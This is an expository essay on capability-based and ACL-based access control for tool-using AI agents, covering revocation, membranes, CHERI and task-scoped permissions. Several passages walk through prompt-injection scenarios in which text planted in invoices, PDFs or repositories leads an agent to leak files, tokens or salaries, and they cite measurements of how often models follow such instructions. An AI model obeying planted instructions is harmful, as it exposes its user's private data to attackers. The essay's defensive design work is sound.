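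Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. A subject's permissions are the access it holds directly, while its authority is everything it can bring about, including through other objects. Alice has permission to send messages to the writer, and through it she has the authority to send Bob integers. They argue that thirty years of formal research had estimated authority from permissions alone, in effect assuming that every program is hostile. That assumption is safe, but it led researchers to conclude that capability systems couldn't enforce policies that programmers were already enforcing with short pieces of trusted code.

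Dana's invoice agent holds a reference to the mail wrapper, and the wrapper can use Dana's whole mail account. If we looked only at permissions, we would conclude that the agent might be able to write to anyone, but the wrapper's code lets it write only to the accountant.

But this is true only if the code is correct. A wrapper that fills in a fixed address is easy to check, but one that decides whether a message is really about invoices is much harder. Even standard patterns can fail in a new setting. Murray used a model checker to test several of them under the conditions of single-threaded programming languages and of operating systems that run many processes at once. Some worked in both settings, but others behaved differently or lost their security properties when moved. *Cerise* contains machine-checked proofs that some sophisticated patterns work even alongside untrusted programs.

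### What makes a reference unforgeable

All of this depends on programs being unable to make up references, which designers have ensured in five main ways:

| Method | What the program handles | Why it can't make one up | Are capabilities separate from data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel tables (KeyKOS, EROS, seL4) | A position in its own table | Only the kernel can write to the table | Yes |
| Tagged memory (CHERI) | A pointer with a hidden tag bit | Ordinary writes switch the tag off | Yes |
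| Memory-safe languages (E, W7) | An object reference | No operation turns data into a reference | Yes |
| Unguessable strings (Amoeba) | A record containing a large random number | There are too many possibilities to guess | Usually not |
| Signed tokens (SPKI, macaroons) | A message with cryptographic proof of its origin | Making a valid proof requires a secret key | No |

In seL4, a program might ask the kernel to send a message using capability `0xFA10`. Like a Unix file descriptor, the number is useless to any other program.

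Shapiro (2005), in *Re: Amoeba's approach to capabilities*, calls the methods in the top three rows "protected" and the other two "unprotected". Shapiro says Boebert agrees that the 1984 argument applies only to unprotected capabilities. With these, sharing is a bigger problem than guessing. A program that legitimately holds the string can give it to someone who shouldn't have it, and a developer can hide a compressed string inside a program, where nobody will notice it. Unguessable strings are marked "usually not" in the table because, as Miller and colleagues note, engineers have designed some systems of this type to avoid the problem.

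Separation also helps if an attacker can read memory. In the March 2026 discussion that Karp started, Shapiro argued that processor flaws such as Spectre and Meltdown, which can expose a program's memory to other programs, may have ended the case for keeping unguessable strings in ordinary memory. An attacker who copies such a string can use it, whereas the bits of a KeyKOS capability are useless because no operation turns them into something the kernel accepts. Karp was less worried about the strings. He reasoned that OAuth also depends on them and protects all kinds of financial transactions, so successful attacks would surely have made the news.

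### Tokens that a model can read

Everything a language model reads and writes is text. If the harness puts an access token into the model's input, the model can copy the token into an email, a file or a tool call, as it can any other text. Boebert's argument therefore applies to the token, however hard it is to guess or forge.

Suppose Dana has a second agent for the payroll. Both agents can read a shared notes file, but only the invoice agent is supposed to write to it, using a token that the agent can see. An attacker sends an invoice containing a prompt injection, which makes the invoice agent copy its token into the notes, along with an instruction to add everyone's salary to the file. The payroll agent reads the notes and follows the instruction. If the payroll agent has a tool that accepts any token the model writes, such as a general tool for web requests, the salaries end up in the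 notes, where the invoice agent can read them and email them out.

Keeping the token out of the model's text is a better defence than scanning messages for it, since a model can write the token backwards or split it in two. Similarly, Shapiro points out that two networked kernels that trust each other can exchange the bits of a capability over an encrypted connection, and the capability stays protected because ordinary programs never see the bits. An agent's harness can hide the token in the same way by giving the model only a label from that run's table of references, so the payroll agent can't use the label if it gets into the notes.

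Another precaution is to issue a signed certificate to a particular public key, as Karp describes, so that it is useless to anyone without the matching secret key. If the harness keeps the secret key, a copy of the certificate is not enough to gain access. A misled agent could still misuse the certificate, or pass on its access if the harness signs every delegation the model proposes.

Agents that work across organisations can't rely on one kernel or one programming language to keep capabilities separate from data. The standards group Karp belongs to has ruled out hardware, operating-system and purely local object capabilities because its specification has to cover delegation between separate domains. The capabilities it standardises will therefore travel between machines as data, and each organisation's harness will have to keep them out of its models' text.

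## Why might capabilities suit tool-using agents?

The main argument for capabilities concerns programs that act for more than one party. An AI agent is often in this position, because it works for Dana while reading text that Dana's suppliers wrote. The standard example, from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), involves a compiler.

### The compiler and the billing file

In the 1970s Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in a SYSX file, so Tymshare gave it permission to write any file in that directory. The billing records were there too, in a file called BILL. When a user named BILL as the debugging file, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write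 in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and the company, but had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. The compiler should have written the debugging output with the user's authority, which did not cover BILL.

Checking the file name would not have solved the problem. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some could legitimately write in SYSX. If the compiler refused only the name BILL, someone would have to update it whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and its user's. This was not enough, because some programs needed more than two authorities and the system protected more than files.

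With capabilities, the company gives the compiler a reference to the statistics file, and the user passes it a reference to the output file. The compiler writes each output through the reference it received for that purpose. Neither the user nor the compiler has a reference to BILL, so the user can't pass one to the compiler.

The compiler still has to track what each capability is for. Miller and colleagues warn that a program that tries all its capabilities until one works can become a confused deputy again.

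### An invoice with instructions in it

Suppose an invoice contains hidden instructions for Dana's agent to forward the contracts folder to an attacker's address, and the model tries to follow them.

If the agent runs as Dana, the attack works. The model writes the path of the contracts folder, the harness attaches Dana's login, and the file service confirms that Dana may read the folder. The mail service then confirms that Dana may email anyone. Both services check Dana's permissions correctly, but Dana chose neither the folder nor the address.

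If the agent has a service account, the outcome depends on what else the account is used for. The agent can't read the contracts if the account has access only to the invoices, but the attack succeeds if somebody added the contracts folder last month so that the agent could list upcoming renewals. Either way, the account can usually send mail to anyone, so the attacker could ask for the invoices instead.

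With two references, the agent can't open the contracts folder, and the mail reference has no address field. The model can write the folder's name and the attacker's address in the summary, but there they are only text. The attacker could still get the model to leave an invoice out of the summary, or to add a request that the accountant send the contracts to the attacker. The accountant might well comply, since the message comes from Dana's account.

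The attacker is in a similar position to Hardy's user who typed "BILL", except that the user could have passed the compiler a reference to a file. An invoice is only text, so its author can't give the agent any authority, and anything the agent does for the attacker is done with Dana's authority.

### Choosing authority for each task

Capabilities make it natural to choose an agent's authority for each task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task requires two read-only tools, but a classic GitHub access token gives the assistant roughly 40, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on all of the user's repositories. An instruction planted in a public repository reportedly exploited this kind of access to make an agent publish its user's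 private repositories.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to scope permissions to the current task rather than to a persistent agent identity. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a proposal for agent protocols from the security company Semgrep, gives an example. An agent that has to summarise quarterly reports asks for permission to read one folder for a few minutes. If a report contains an instruction to delete files and the agent tries to follow it, the server refuses because the agent has no capability for deleting.

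However, it is hard to know in advance which rights an open-ended task will need. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, the user next asks the assistant to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the task after that may involve another repository. The agent could ask the user for each extra right, but this may not provide much protection, since one company reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

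Software can try to predict which permissions a task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used 600 sample tasks from an invented company with 15 kinds of permission. Limiting agents to the permissions their department might need removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted unnecessary exposure created by granting every permission. Adding a classifier that chose permissions from each task's description raised this to 84.4%, but that figure also counts permissions the classifier was wrong to remove. The classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, while Noyan had decided beforehand that the rate should be below 10% for a deployable system.

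Another approach is to add rights during the task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a system in which the agent starts with a few rights and can request others. A monitor issues a temporary handle if the request fits a rule in the task's contract, and withdraws it once that part of the work is finished. This helps when whoever wrote the contract knew the agent might need a certain file but not whether it would. The agent still can't get a file that no rule covers.

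A harness can easily give an agent a new reference mid-task, but a person or a rule must still determine whether the agent should have it.

### A separate subject for each piece of work

Agents often divide a job among helpers that exist for a few minutes. Capability systems suit this because they let programs create new subjects freely.

In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested how much it helps to divide rights among helpers. A coordinating agent had to repair a small Python program using three helpers, which ran the tests, edited the code and checked the result. The project contained an injected instruction to run a program or write a file unrelated to the repair. The table shows the results for 75 runs of each arrangement.

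| Rights | Runs in which the injected action happened | Successful repairs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority for every agent | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all the agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| Separate rights for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The shared policy had to allow writing to the source code so that an agent could make the repair. The agent running the tests could therefore write there too, although it only needed to read the output, which might contain the attacker's text. With separate rights, only the editing agent could write. The experiment was small, with five simple bugs and one model, but the difference between 33 and 3 is large.

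The result is also good evidence for a rival approach, keeping ACLs but giving every task or helper its own narrow identity. Bouras and colleagues say their system, CapScope, is not an object-capability system. The model still writes file names, and the harness looks them up in the calling agent's table. An ACL system with a fresh identity for each helper could enforce the same limits.

Dana could do something similar by creating an account for one invoice run, giving it access only to the invoice folder, and adding a mail rule that allows only the accountant's address. This would stop the attack as effectively as the two references. Parkinson and colleagues note that current industry guidance instead recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, and an agent that does many kinds of work will then have more permissions than any one task requires.

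The two approaches differ more when a run has several rights for different purposes. Suppose Dana's agent also records invoices in a ledger and saves a copy of its summary under a file name the model chooses. An invoice could contain an instruction to save the summary under the ledger's name. If the model followed it, the summary would replace the ledger, because the run's identity has permission to write there. The debugging output replaced Tymshare's billing records in much the same way. With references, the tool for saving summaries could write only to the summary file, and the ledger tool could only add entries. The model might still add a false entry, but it couldn't overwrite the ledger.

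Whether capabilities are worth adopting depends partly on what a company already has. serefayar's *OCapN and Structural Authority in Agentic AI* argues for connecting agents through object capabilities, but acknowledges that the learning curve is steep, the tools are immature, and a company must commit to a new architecture rather than adopt it gradually. A company that already runs on accounts could probably get much of the benefit sooner by giving each account fewer permissions.

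### Names that an attacker supplies

When a model writes the name of a resource, anyone who can influence the model can influence the name. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and create an issue in a particular GitHub repository. Hidden text in one PDF tells the agent to create the issue in the attacker's repository instead. A list of permitted tools can't block this, because the user did ask the agent to create an issue. The model could also name the wrong repository by accident, if it mistook a table heading for the repository's name.

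If the harness turns the user's choice of repository into a reference before the agent reads the PDFs, the tool doesn't need a repository field. Zheng and colleagues keep the field but have a checker confirm that its value came from the user's request. In both designs, the PDFs can supply the text of the issue but can't determine which repository it is filed in.

Capabilities work less well for tools that take free text. A shell command can read files, delete directories or contact servers, and a database query can name any table. A reference to an unrestricted shell is a single capability, but it gives an agent authority over everything the shell can reach.

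Restricting which commands an agent can run is only a partial solution. CapScope can limit an agent to running `pytest`, a program that tests Python code. But `pytest` runs code from the project, and an attacker may have written some of it. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend a sandbox as well.

A capability designer could make the sandbox part of the reference by giving the agent a shell that can access only one folder and has no network connection. In CaMeL and TACIT, the model instead writes code, and the system controls what that code can do. Both approaches require someone to build a narrower tool, and a tool that accepts arbitrary commands remains dangerous if it can reach anything valuable.

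### Damage limited to what the agent holds

If an agent can act only through its references, its user can work out the worst it could do before starting it. This is much harder when an agent collects tools from many sources. As Semgrep points out, an agent connected to separate servers for files, databases, email and shell commands can use all of them at any time, so an instruction hidden in an email can lead it to run a shell command. An agent that holds only an email reference can't run that command, even if the attacker misleads the model.

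But an agent usually needs more than one reference, and the model can pick the wrong one. Suppose Dana adds a reference for writing to a supplier, so that the agent can ask about missing invoices. A hidden instruction might make the agent send the supplier the summary meant for the accountant. Dana granted both mail references deliberately, so the harness can't detect the mistake from the references alone.

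In *Confused deputy*, a July mailing-list discussion among capability designers, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved that a capability system can't contain a confused deputy. William ML Leslie replied that it can, because a program could put its capabilities in a table and let its client choose one. A harness that lets the model choose references by label does this. Miller added that a deputy is safe if it identifies resources only by capabilities, but that many ordinary programs don't meet this strict condition.

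Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities can't prevent every attack of this kind. In their basic definition, a program is safe if, for each protected location, the attacker either can't affect what the program leaves there or could have written the same thing directly. Capabilities provide this protection when the attacker has to supply the reference, as in the compiler story, but not when the program already has the reference and the attacker influences only the data, as when a web server copies a visitor's text into a database.

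Dana's agent is like the web server, since it already has the mail reference and the invoices influence what it sends. Capabilities would prevent these attacks completely if the agent held references only to things the attacker could already change, but then it couldn't do its job. Rajani and colleagues show that tracking where data came from can prevent more of the attacks, but it adds work while the program runs.

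Dana can reduce the risk by carefully choosing which references to give each run. According to Parkinson and colleagues, the dangerous combination is private data, untrusted text and a way to communicate with outsiders. Dana could have one run summarise the invoices for the accountant and another write to the supplier without access to the invoices. Taking away the folder reference halfway through a single run wouldn't be enough, because the model would already have read the invoices.

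### Exposed tools and unchecked arguments

Common agent frameworks mostly control which tools a model can use, not what it does with them. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026), Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. By default, none of them checks the actual values in a tool call against a policy before running the call.

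LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex look up the tool the model names and run it with the model's arguments. They can describe the arguments with a schema, but an attacker's account number has the same format as any other. Developers can add a step in which a person approves the call. Stripe's toolkit limits the agent to chosen actions, and the access key sets further limits. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on the amount, customer and other details the model supplies. The audit didn't cover the code on Stripe's own servers, which may make more checks.

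All three have a control that Mellafe Zuvic calls "capability gating", which here means deciding which tools to expose to the model. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes the tools that an agent can invoke from the actions that it is authorised to take.

To demonstrate the problem, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain executed the call on a simulated payment system. Real models make such calls fairly often. In a related test of 27 models, planted text presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, and the 15 flagship models did so 19% of the time.

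Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that checks each call against a policy that the operator has written and the model can't change:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Restricted arguments, such as account numbers, must have values that the policy allows.
3. An amount of money must be a finite number between zero and a set maximum.
4. If a repeated call could do harm, it must come with a trusted key that guards against repetition.
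5. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error.

ScopeGate blocked the change of payout account, all 48 prepared attempts to get around its checks, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could adapt after each refusal. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. The prepared attempts had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount. These are small tests by ScopeGate's developer, but they show that ordinary code can block calls that the frameworks let through.

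An object-capability designer would agree that exposing a tool is not enough to settle how the model may use it, but would say this is because the reference to the tool grants too much authority. A tool that accepts any account number gives the model authority to choose any account. The designer would replace the number with a reference to an account, so that the model could choose only among accounts that the harness had already given it.

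Some tool arguments can't be replaced by references. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes recipients, paths, queries and amounts among the arguments that least privilege should cover. A recipient or a path identifies a resource, but an amount doesn't. A refund tool could hold a reference to a fund containing $200, but the fund's code would still have to check that each refund was a valid number and that enough money remained. Runtime checks are therefore useful in capability designs too, and *AGENTCAP* (2026) is one system that combines them with capabilities.

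Someone also has to decide which account references to create, and could use the same list of approved accounts that ScopeGate uses. The two designs would give the same protection to a business with one payout account, but they could differ for a shop that handles complaints from thousands of customers. If ScopeGate's policy allows refunds to every customer, text in one customer's complaint could trigger a refund to another. A reference created for that complaint would allow a refund only to the customer who sent the complaint. The shop could get the same result with ScopeGate by writing a separate policy for each complaint.

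## Can a capability be taken back?

If a shop gives its agent a refund reference for one complaint, the reference should stop working once the shop settles the complaint. Ending previously granted access is called revocation, and many researchers have believed that capability systems can't do it. Miller and colleagues call this belief the "Irrevocability Myth". One of their examples is the 2001 comparison by Chander, Dean and Mitchell, which describes revocation as "infeasible" when capabilities are unforgeable references.

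The belief that a capability can't be taken back has a reasonable basis, which Saltzer and Schroeder explained in 1975 in *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*. Suppose Doe gives Smith a capability to read a segment of memory, then realises that the segment contains confidential information. Smith has stored a copy of the capability somewhere Doe doesn't know about, and may have given copies to others. Doe can destroy the segment, but this also cuts off everyone Doe still trusts. Under an ACL, Doe could delete Smith's entry, and the system would refuse Smith's next request.

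In practice, ACL systems can be slow to end access, because many check the list once and then reuse the answer. A Unix program that has already opened a file can usually keep reading it after the owner removes the program's permission.

Some early capability machines restricted where programs could store capabilities, so that the system had fewer places to search for them. Saltzer and Schroeder thought these restrictions removed much of what made capabilities useful, since programs must copy them freely to pass each procedure exactly the arguments it needs.

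### Switching off a forwarder

In 1974 David Redell proposed a way to revoke access without finding the copies. The owner shares a reference to an intermediate object instead of the resource, and can later disable that object. Suppose Alice wants Bob to have access to a file for a week. Alice can use a pair of objects, F and R:

```
make_revocable(target):
    R = new object with
        forward(message):
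            if target is empty: fail
            return target.send(message)
        revoke():
            target = empty
    F = new object with
        any message:
            return R.forward(message)
    return F, R
```

1. Alice makes F and R for the file, sends F to Bob and keeps R.
2. When Bob asks F to read the file, F passes the request to R, R passes it to the file, and the answer comes back the same way. Bob can use F as if it were the file.
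3. At the end of the week, Alice calls `R.revoke()`, and R drops its reference to the file.
4. Bob's next request fails.

Bob still holds F, and Alice can't take it away. Miller and colleagues accept that the "myth" is literally true in this sense, but F no longer gives Bob access to anything.

If Bob has passed F to Ted, Ted loses access at the same moment, because Ted's requests also go through R. Alice doesn't need to know about Ted. If Ted was doing legitimate work, though, Alice will have to provide a new forwarder. If Bob had put a second forwarder around F before passing it on, he could cut off Ted alone, and Alice could still cut off both.

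The main drawback is that Alice has to plan ahead. If Bob already has a direct reference to the file, she can't revoke his access by making a forwarder afterwards, whereas the owner of an ACL can remove any entry without preparing for it. Alice also needs a separate forwarder for each person whose access she might have to revoke separately.

An agent's harness can plan for revocation automatically by creating a forwarder for every reference it grants. If the agent shares the reference with a helper, both should use the same forwarder. If the harness only deleted the entry in the agent's own table, the helper's entry would still work.

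Forwarders also add steps to every request. The security researcher Paul Karger suggested that hardware could store where a chain of forwarders leads and skip the intermediate steps. According to Miller and colleagues, the operating systems KeyKOS and EROS use this technique.

Revoking access doesn't undo earlier uses of it. If R has already passed on a request to overwrite the file, the overwrite may still finish after Alice calls `revoke()`. Bob also keeps whatever he has read, and could have given Ted a copy.

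### Revoking everything that came through

Switching off a simple forwarder doesn't revoke direct references the agent has already obtained through it. Suppose Dana gives the invoice agent a forwarder to a folder, and the agent uses it to open the March invoice. The folder returns a reference to that file, and the forwarder passes it on unchanged. If Dana then switches off the forwarder, the agent can't open any more invoices, but its direct reference to the March invoice still works.

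A membrane, which wraps every reference that passes through it, closes this gap if all the wrappers share one switch:

```
make_membrane(target):
    active = true
    wrap(x):
        if x is plain data: return x
        return new object with
            any message(arguments):
                if not active: fail
                result = x.message(wrap each argument)
                return wrap(result)
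    revoke():
        active = false
    return wrap(target), revoke
```

The agent now receives a wrapped reference to the March invoice. When Dana calls `revoke`, the folder and every file the agent opened through it become unreachable together, including any file the agent has shared with a helper. The folder also can no longer use any references the agent passed to it.

A complete membrane must also keep track of its own wrappers. If the agent passes a wrapped file back to the folder, perhaps to have the file deleted, the membrane should recognise the wrapper and give the folder the original file.

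Plain data passes through unwrapped, so the agent keeps the text of the invoices. If that text contains a password or a private download link, the agent can still use it after Dana revokes access to the folder.

### Deleting the copies

A system that controls every capability can delete the copies instead. The seL4 kernel keeps a capability derivation tree, which records which capabilities were derived from which others. If Alice has shared the original capability for some memory, she can ask the kernel to delete every capability derived from it while keeping the original. *Cornucopia Reloaded* (Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues, 2024) calls this general approach hierarchical revocation because it removes whole branches of the tree of delegations.

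With such a tree, Alice doesn't need to set up a forwarder in advance, but the kernel has to maintain the tree, and revocation takes longer when there are more copies to delete. The tree covers only capabilities that the kernel manages, so the kernel can't use it to revoke a token stored on another company's server.

CHERI, the processor design whose pointers carry a hidden tag, doesn't keep a record of this kind. Programs copy pointers constantly, and to revoke one, the system has to search for every copy. *PICASSO* (Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues, 2026) explains that CHERI's design favours fast memory access over efficient revocation.

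The usual reason for revoking CHERI pointers is to reuse memory safely. When a program frees a block of memory, the allocator, which manages the program's memory, may later use the same block for something else. An old pointer to the block would then give access to the new contents. A system called Cornucopia prevents this as follows:

1. The allocator puts the freed block in quarantine and marks it in a bitmap.
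2. When the quarantine reaches a set share of the program's heap, typically 25% according to *CHERI-D* (2026), a sweep begins.
3. The sweep searches the processor's registers and the program's memory, as well as memory that the kernel holds for it. As *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) explains, it clears the tag of every capability that points to a marked block, so the program can no longer use that capability.
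4. The allocator can then reuse the block.

In the original version, the program had to stop while the system rechecked memory that had changed during the sweep. Cornucopia Reloaded mostly avoids this pause. If the program tries to load a capability from a page that the sweep hasn't reached, the processor interrupts it and the system checks that page first. In a server test by Filardo and colleagues, this reduced the average pause from about 8.7 milliseconds to 0.3.

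Researchers have measured quite different costs for revoking CHERI pointers, including in the original evaluation, *Cornucopia*:

| Test | Processor | Worst slowdown | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cornucopia* | Prototype with several cores | 8.9% | Average slowdown under 2% |
| Filardo and colleagues, Cornucopia Reloaded | Arm's experimental Morello chip | 29.4% | 12.8% fewer requests handled in the server test |
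| Gülmez and colleagues, sweeping as in Cornucopia Reloaded | Prototype with one core | 268% | Average slowdown 11%; 34% more memory |
| Gülmez and colleagues, PICASSO | Prototype with one core | 38% | Average slowdown 5%; 8% more memory |

The processors and test conditions differed between rows, so only the last two are directly comparable. With only one core, the program has to stop whenever the sweep runs. A second core reduced the 268% slowdown to 90%. The slowdown also depends heavily on how quickly a program frees memory. The program with the 268% slowdown made about 130 million allocations and triggered 2,792 sweeps, while most of the others triggered fewer than 20.

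PICASSO reduces the overhead by bringing back a limited form of indirection. Each capability carries an identifier for its block of memory, and the processor checks a table to see whether it is still valid. Freeing the block changes one entry in the table, which disables every copy of the capability at once, much as Alice's call to `R.revoke()` does. The system has only about two million identifiers, so it still needs an occasional sweep before it can reuse them.

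With Cornucopia, an old pointer may keep working until the sweep finishes. Filardo and colleagues consider this a tolerable compromise, since the allocator hasn't yet given the block to anyone else. But it would be a poor way to end an untrusted program's access, because the program could keep reading the block until then. The sweep also revokes every pointer to a block except the allocator's own, so it can't remove Bob's access and leave Carol's.

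CHERIoT, a version for small devices, prevents the delay by checking the bitmap each time a program loads a capability from memory. Gülmez and colleagues think this is practical only on devices with little memory.

### Expiry dates and blocklists

No kernel can find all the copies of a signed token, which might be in a file, an email or another company's database. The service that accepts the token has to refuse it instead.

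In the storage design that Chaudhuri analysed, an access-control server checks the policy and issues signed capabilities, and a storage server carries out any request that comes with a valid one. If a user obtains a capability and then loses access under the policy, the capability still works because the storage server never checks the policy.

Chaudhuri's solution uses a clock that both servers share. A capability issued during one tick expires at the next, and changes to the policy take effect only then. The old capabilities and the old policy therefore end together, so nobody can use a capability after it is officially revoked. But this works partly by delaying the official revocation. If a tick lasts ten minutes, Doe may have to wait almost ten minutes for Smith's access to end.

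Shorter ticks would reduce the wait but require more renewals. An agent working for two hours would need about 12 capabilities per resource with ten-minute ticks, or 120 with one-minute ticks. If the access-control server went down, the agent would soon have to stop.

Expiry is still a good default for agents, because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to revoke access. Dana could give each invoice run a token that lasts an hour. If a run took longer, the harness could request a new token, and Dana's system could deny the request.

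A service that needs to end access before a token expires can keep a blocklist of revoked tokens and check it at every request. It can delete an entry once the token expires, so short lifetimes keep the list short. If each token includes the chain of signatures behind it, blocking Bob's token can also block the tokens that Bob derived from it for Ted.

Signed tokens are appealing partly because a service can check them without asking anyone else. A blocklist takes away that advantage, because every service that accepts the token needs an up-to-date copy of the list. If a service can't get one, it must either refuse valid tokens or risk accepting revoked ones. The service consults the list at each request, as it would an ACL, but the list contains the tokens to refuse instead of the people to admit.

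Neither method necessarily stops a request that the service has already accepted. If an agent has started a bank transfer, the bank needs a separate way to cancel it.

### Taking back an agent's access during a task

Agents often need a resource for only part of a task. Santos-Grueiro calls access that outlasts its purpose "lingering authority". Portico's temporary handles address this problem.

The task contract lists what the agent can use from the start, what it can request later, what is forbidden, and which events end each temporary grant. In the main example, a coding agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its test, and the contract allows it to request a second source file, `serialization.py`. The task proceeds like this:

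1. The agent tries to read some notes about packaging the software. Portico refuses, because no rule in the contract allows it.
2. The agent requests access to `serialization.py`. The request matches a rule, so Portico creates a grant.
3. At the next turn, the agent sees new handles for the file. Each handle is a label such as `g0001:r1`, and Portico keeps a record of the task, the file and the kind of access it stands for. The handle is also "epoch-bound", meaning that it is valid only while this particular grant is open.
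4. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
5. The tests pass, which the contract lists as a closing event. Portico closes the grant and removes the handles from the agent's list of options.
6. If the agent tries an old handle, Portico rejects it before anything happens to the file.

The event that closes a grant has to come from a source Portico trusts, such as a test that Portico ran itself, the software managing the workflow, or a person. The model can't extend a grant by writing that it still needs the file. Once the grant closes, the model needs a new grant to get the file back, and that requires a new trusted event.

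To test revocation separately from the rest of the design, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that gave the agent the same access at the same points but never took it back. Both versions completed all ten runs of one test without breaking the contract. When the agent tried to reread a file after its grant had closed, Portico refused and the other version allowed it, in all ten runs of each.

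Another test checked whether a handle could still make changes after its grant had closed. In six cases, a script used a handle to write to a file, waited for the grant to close, and tried to write again. Portico carried out none of the six forbidden writes, while the version without revocation carried out all six. The results were the same in six cases where a real model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, was told to reuse old handles. Those cases included changes to files and to a code repository's records, as well as network requests.

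These results are almost inevitable, because a system that never cancels handles will accept old ones. Santos-Grueiro describes the scripted writes as a check that the protocol works as designed, and says the live cases don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed. The samples are very small, and Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs of a task as checks on reproducibility, not as independent samples.

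A third version still showed the model a broad range of possible actions but checked each handle before using it. It also carried out none of the six forbidden actions in either the scripted or the live cases, so removing the old handles from the model's view was not what prevented them. Hiding the unavailable options had a mixed effect on how often the model attempted something forbidden. Portico blocked 67 attempts in one set of runs, compared with 84 for the version that showed more options, but 48 in another set, compared with 39.

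Revocation can also stop an agent from finishing its work. In a supplementary test on real software projects, agents completed the task in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model under Portico, and in all 42 under a version that never revoked access. Some contracts closed a grant too early or provided no way to renew it, and some models failed to request a new grant. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write.

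Portico's guarantees depend on every tool call going through Portico, and on Portico correctly identifying which resources each call will affect, which is difficult for shell commands. Portico also enforces mistakes in the contract. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately added a rule for the wrong file, the agent could access that file even though the access should have been forbidden.

The test harness handled one request at a time, so a grant could not close during a call. A system that runs calls in parallel would have to check the handle again immediately before each action took effect, but the model's context would still contain anything already read.

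Both versions used handles, so the comparison tests the value of revocation and doesn't show whether capabilities are better than ACLs. An ACL system could give each run its own account and delete the account's entry for `serialization.py` when the tests passed. If the service checked the list at every request, it would refuse the later reads and writes, as Portico did.

The two approaches could differ if an agent needed the same file for two overlapping parts of a task. Portico could give it two handles and cancel one without affecting the other. An ordinary ACL would have a single entry for the agent and the file, so the harness would have to track both reasons for access and delete the entry only when neither applied.

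## Can anyone find out who holds access?

Dana can revoke an agent's access to the payroll file only after noticing that the agent has it. Access review means checking who can use a resource now. Dana might also want to know who could gain access later, and who has already opened the file. A system can make one of these easy to find out and the others hard.

### Finding every copy

With an ACL, Dana can start by reading the payroll file's list. A pure capability system has no such list, because each holder keeps its own capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that the only way to identify everyone who could reach a segment of memory was to search every segment in the system for copies of the capability. If a copy turned up in Smith's catalogue, the reviewer would have to find everyone who could reach that catalogue, perhaps through catalogues of their own. The search would also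 have to bypass the system's normal protection. Forwarders let Dana cut off the copies without finding them, but they do little to help her work out who has a copy.

Capabilities make the search easier than ACLs do if Dana starts from the agent instead of the file. Lopriore explains in *Access control lists in password capability environments* that a subject's capability list makes it easy to see what the subject can reach, whereas in an ACL system somebody has to inspect every resource's list.

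Designers have tried several ways to make copies easier to find. Saltzer and Schroeder describe every method in this table except the last, which comes from Gligor's *Review and revocation of access privileges distributed through capabilities* (1979).

| Method | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy bit | If the bit is off, a borrower can use the capability but can't store a copy | It also prevents useful sharing |
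| Capability-holding segments | Programs can store capabilities only in certain segments, perhaps one per user, so a reviewer searches only those | Programs can't keep capabilities alongside related data |
| Short-term memory only | Programs can't save capabilities to long-term storage | Capabilities vanish at shutdown, so the system needs another way to reissue them, such as an ACL |
| Depth counter | The processor limits how long a chain of capabilities a program can follow | Legitimate long chains fail, and a reviewer must still trace the short ones |
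| Propagation graph | The operating system records who copied each capability | The graph takes up memory, and the system must keep it up to date |

With a depth limit of three, a program could use its main catalogue (depth one) to reach a smaller catalogue (depth two) and then a file (depth three). If the file contained another capability, the program couldn't load it. A reviewer would therefore never have to trace a chain past depth three.

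Gligor's method doesn't restrict copying. The graph is stored in the memory of the subjects that make the copies, but they can't access it. Separate operating-system processes update it while the system runs. The derivation tree in the seL4 kernel is a similar record.

### What an access list leaves out

An ACL may not name everyone who has access. If the payroll file's list has an entry for "Finance", Dana has to look up who is in that group, and the group may contain other groups. The file may also inherit permissions from its folder.

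Cloud services add more layers of policy. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, administrators attach some policies to resources and others to identities, and an organisation can set limits that override both. In June 2025, AWS introduced a tool that combines all these policies to list which of an organisation's own users and roles can reach selected resources (AWS, 2025). A related tool checks for access from outside the organisation. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, this second tool translates policies into logical statements and uses automated solvers to work out what the policies allow.

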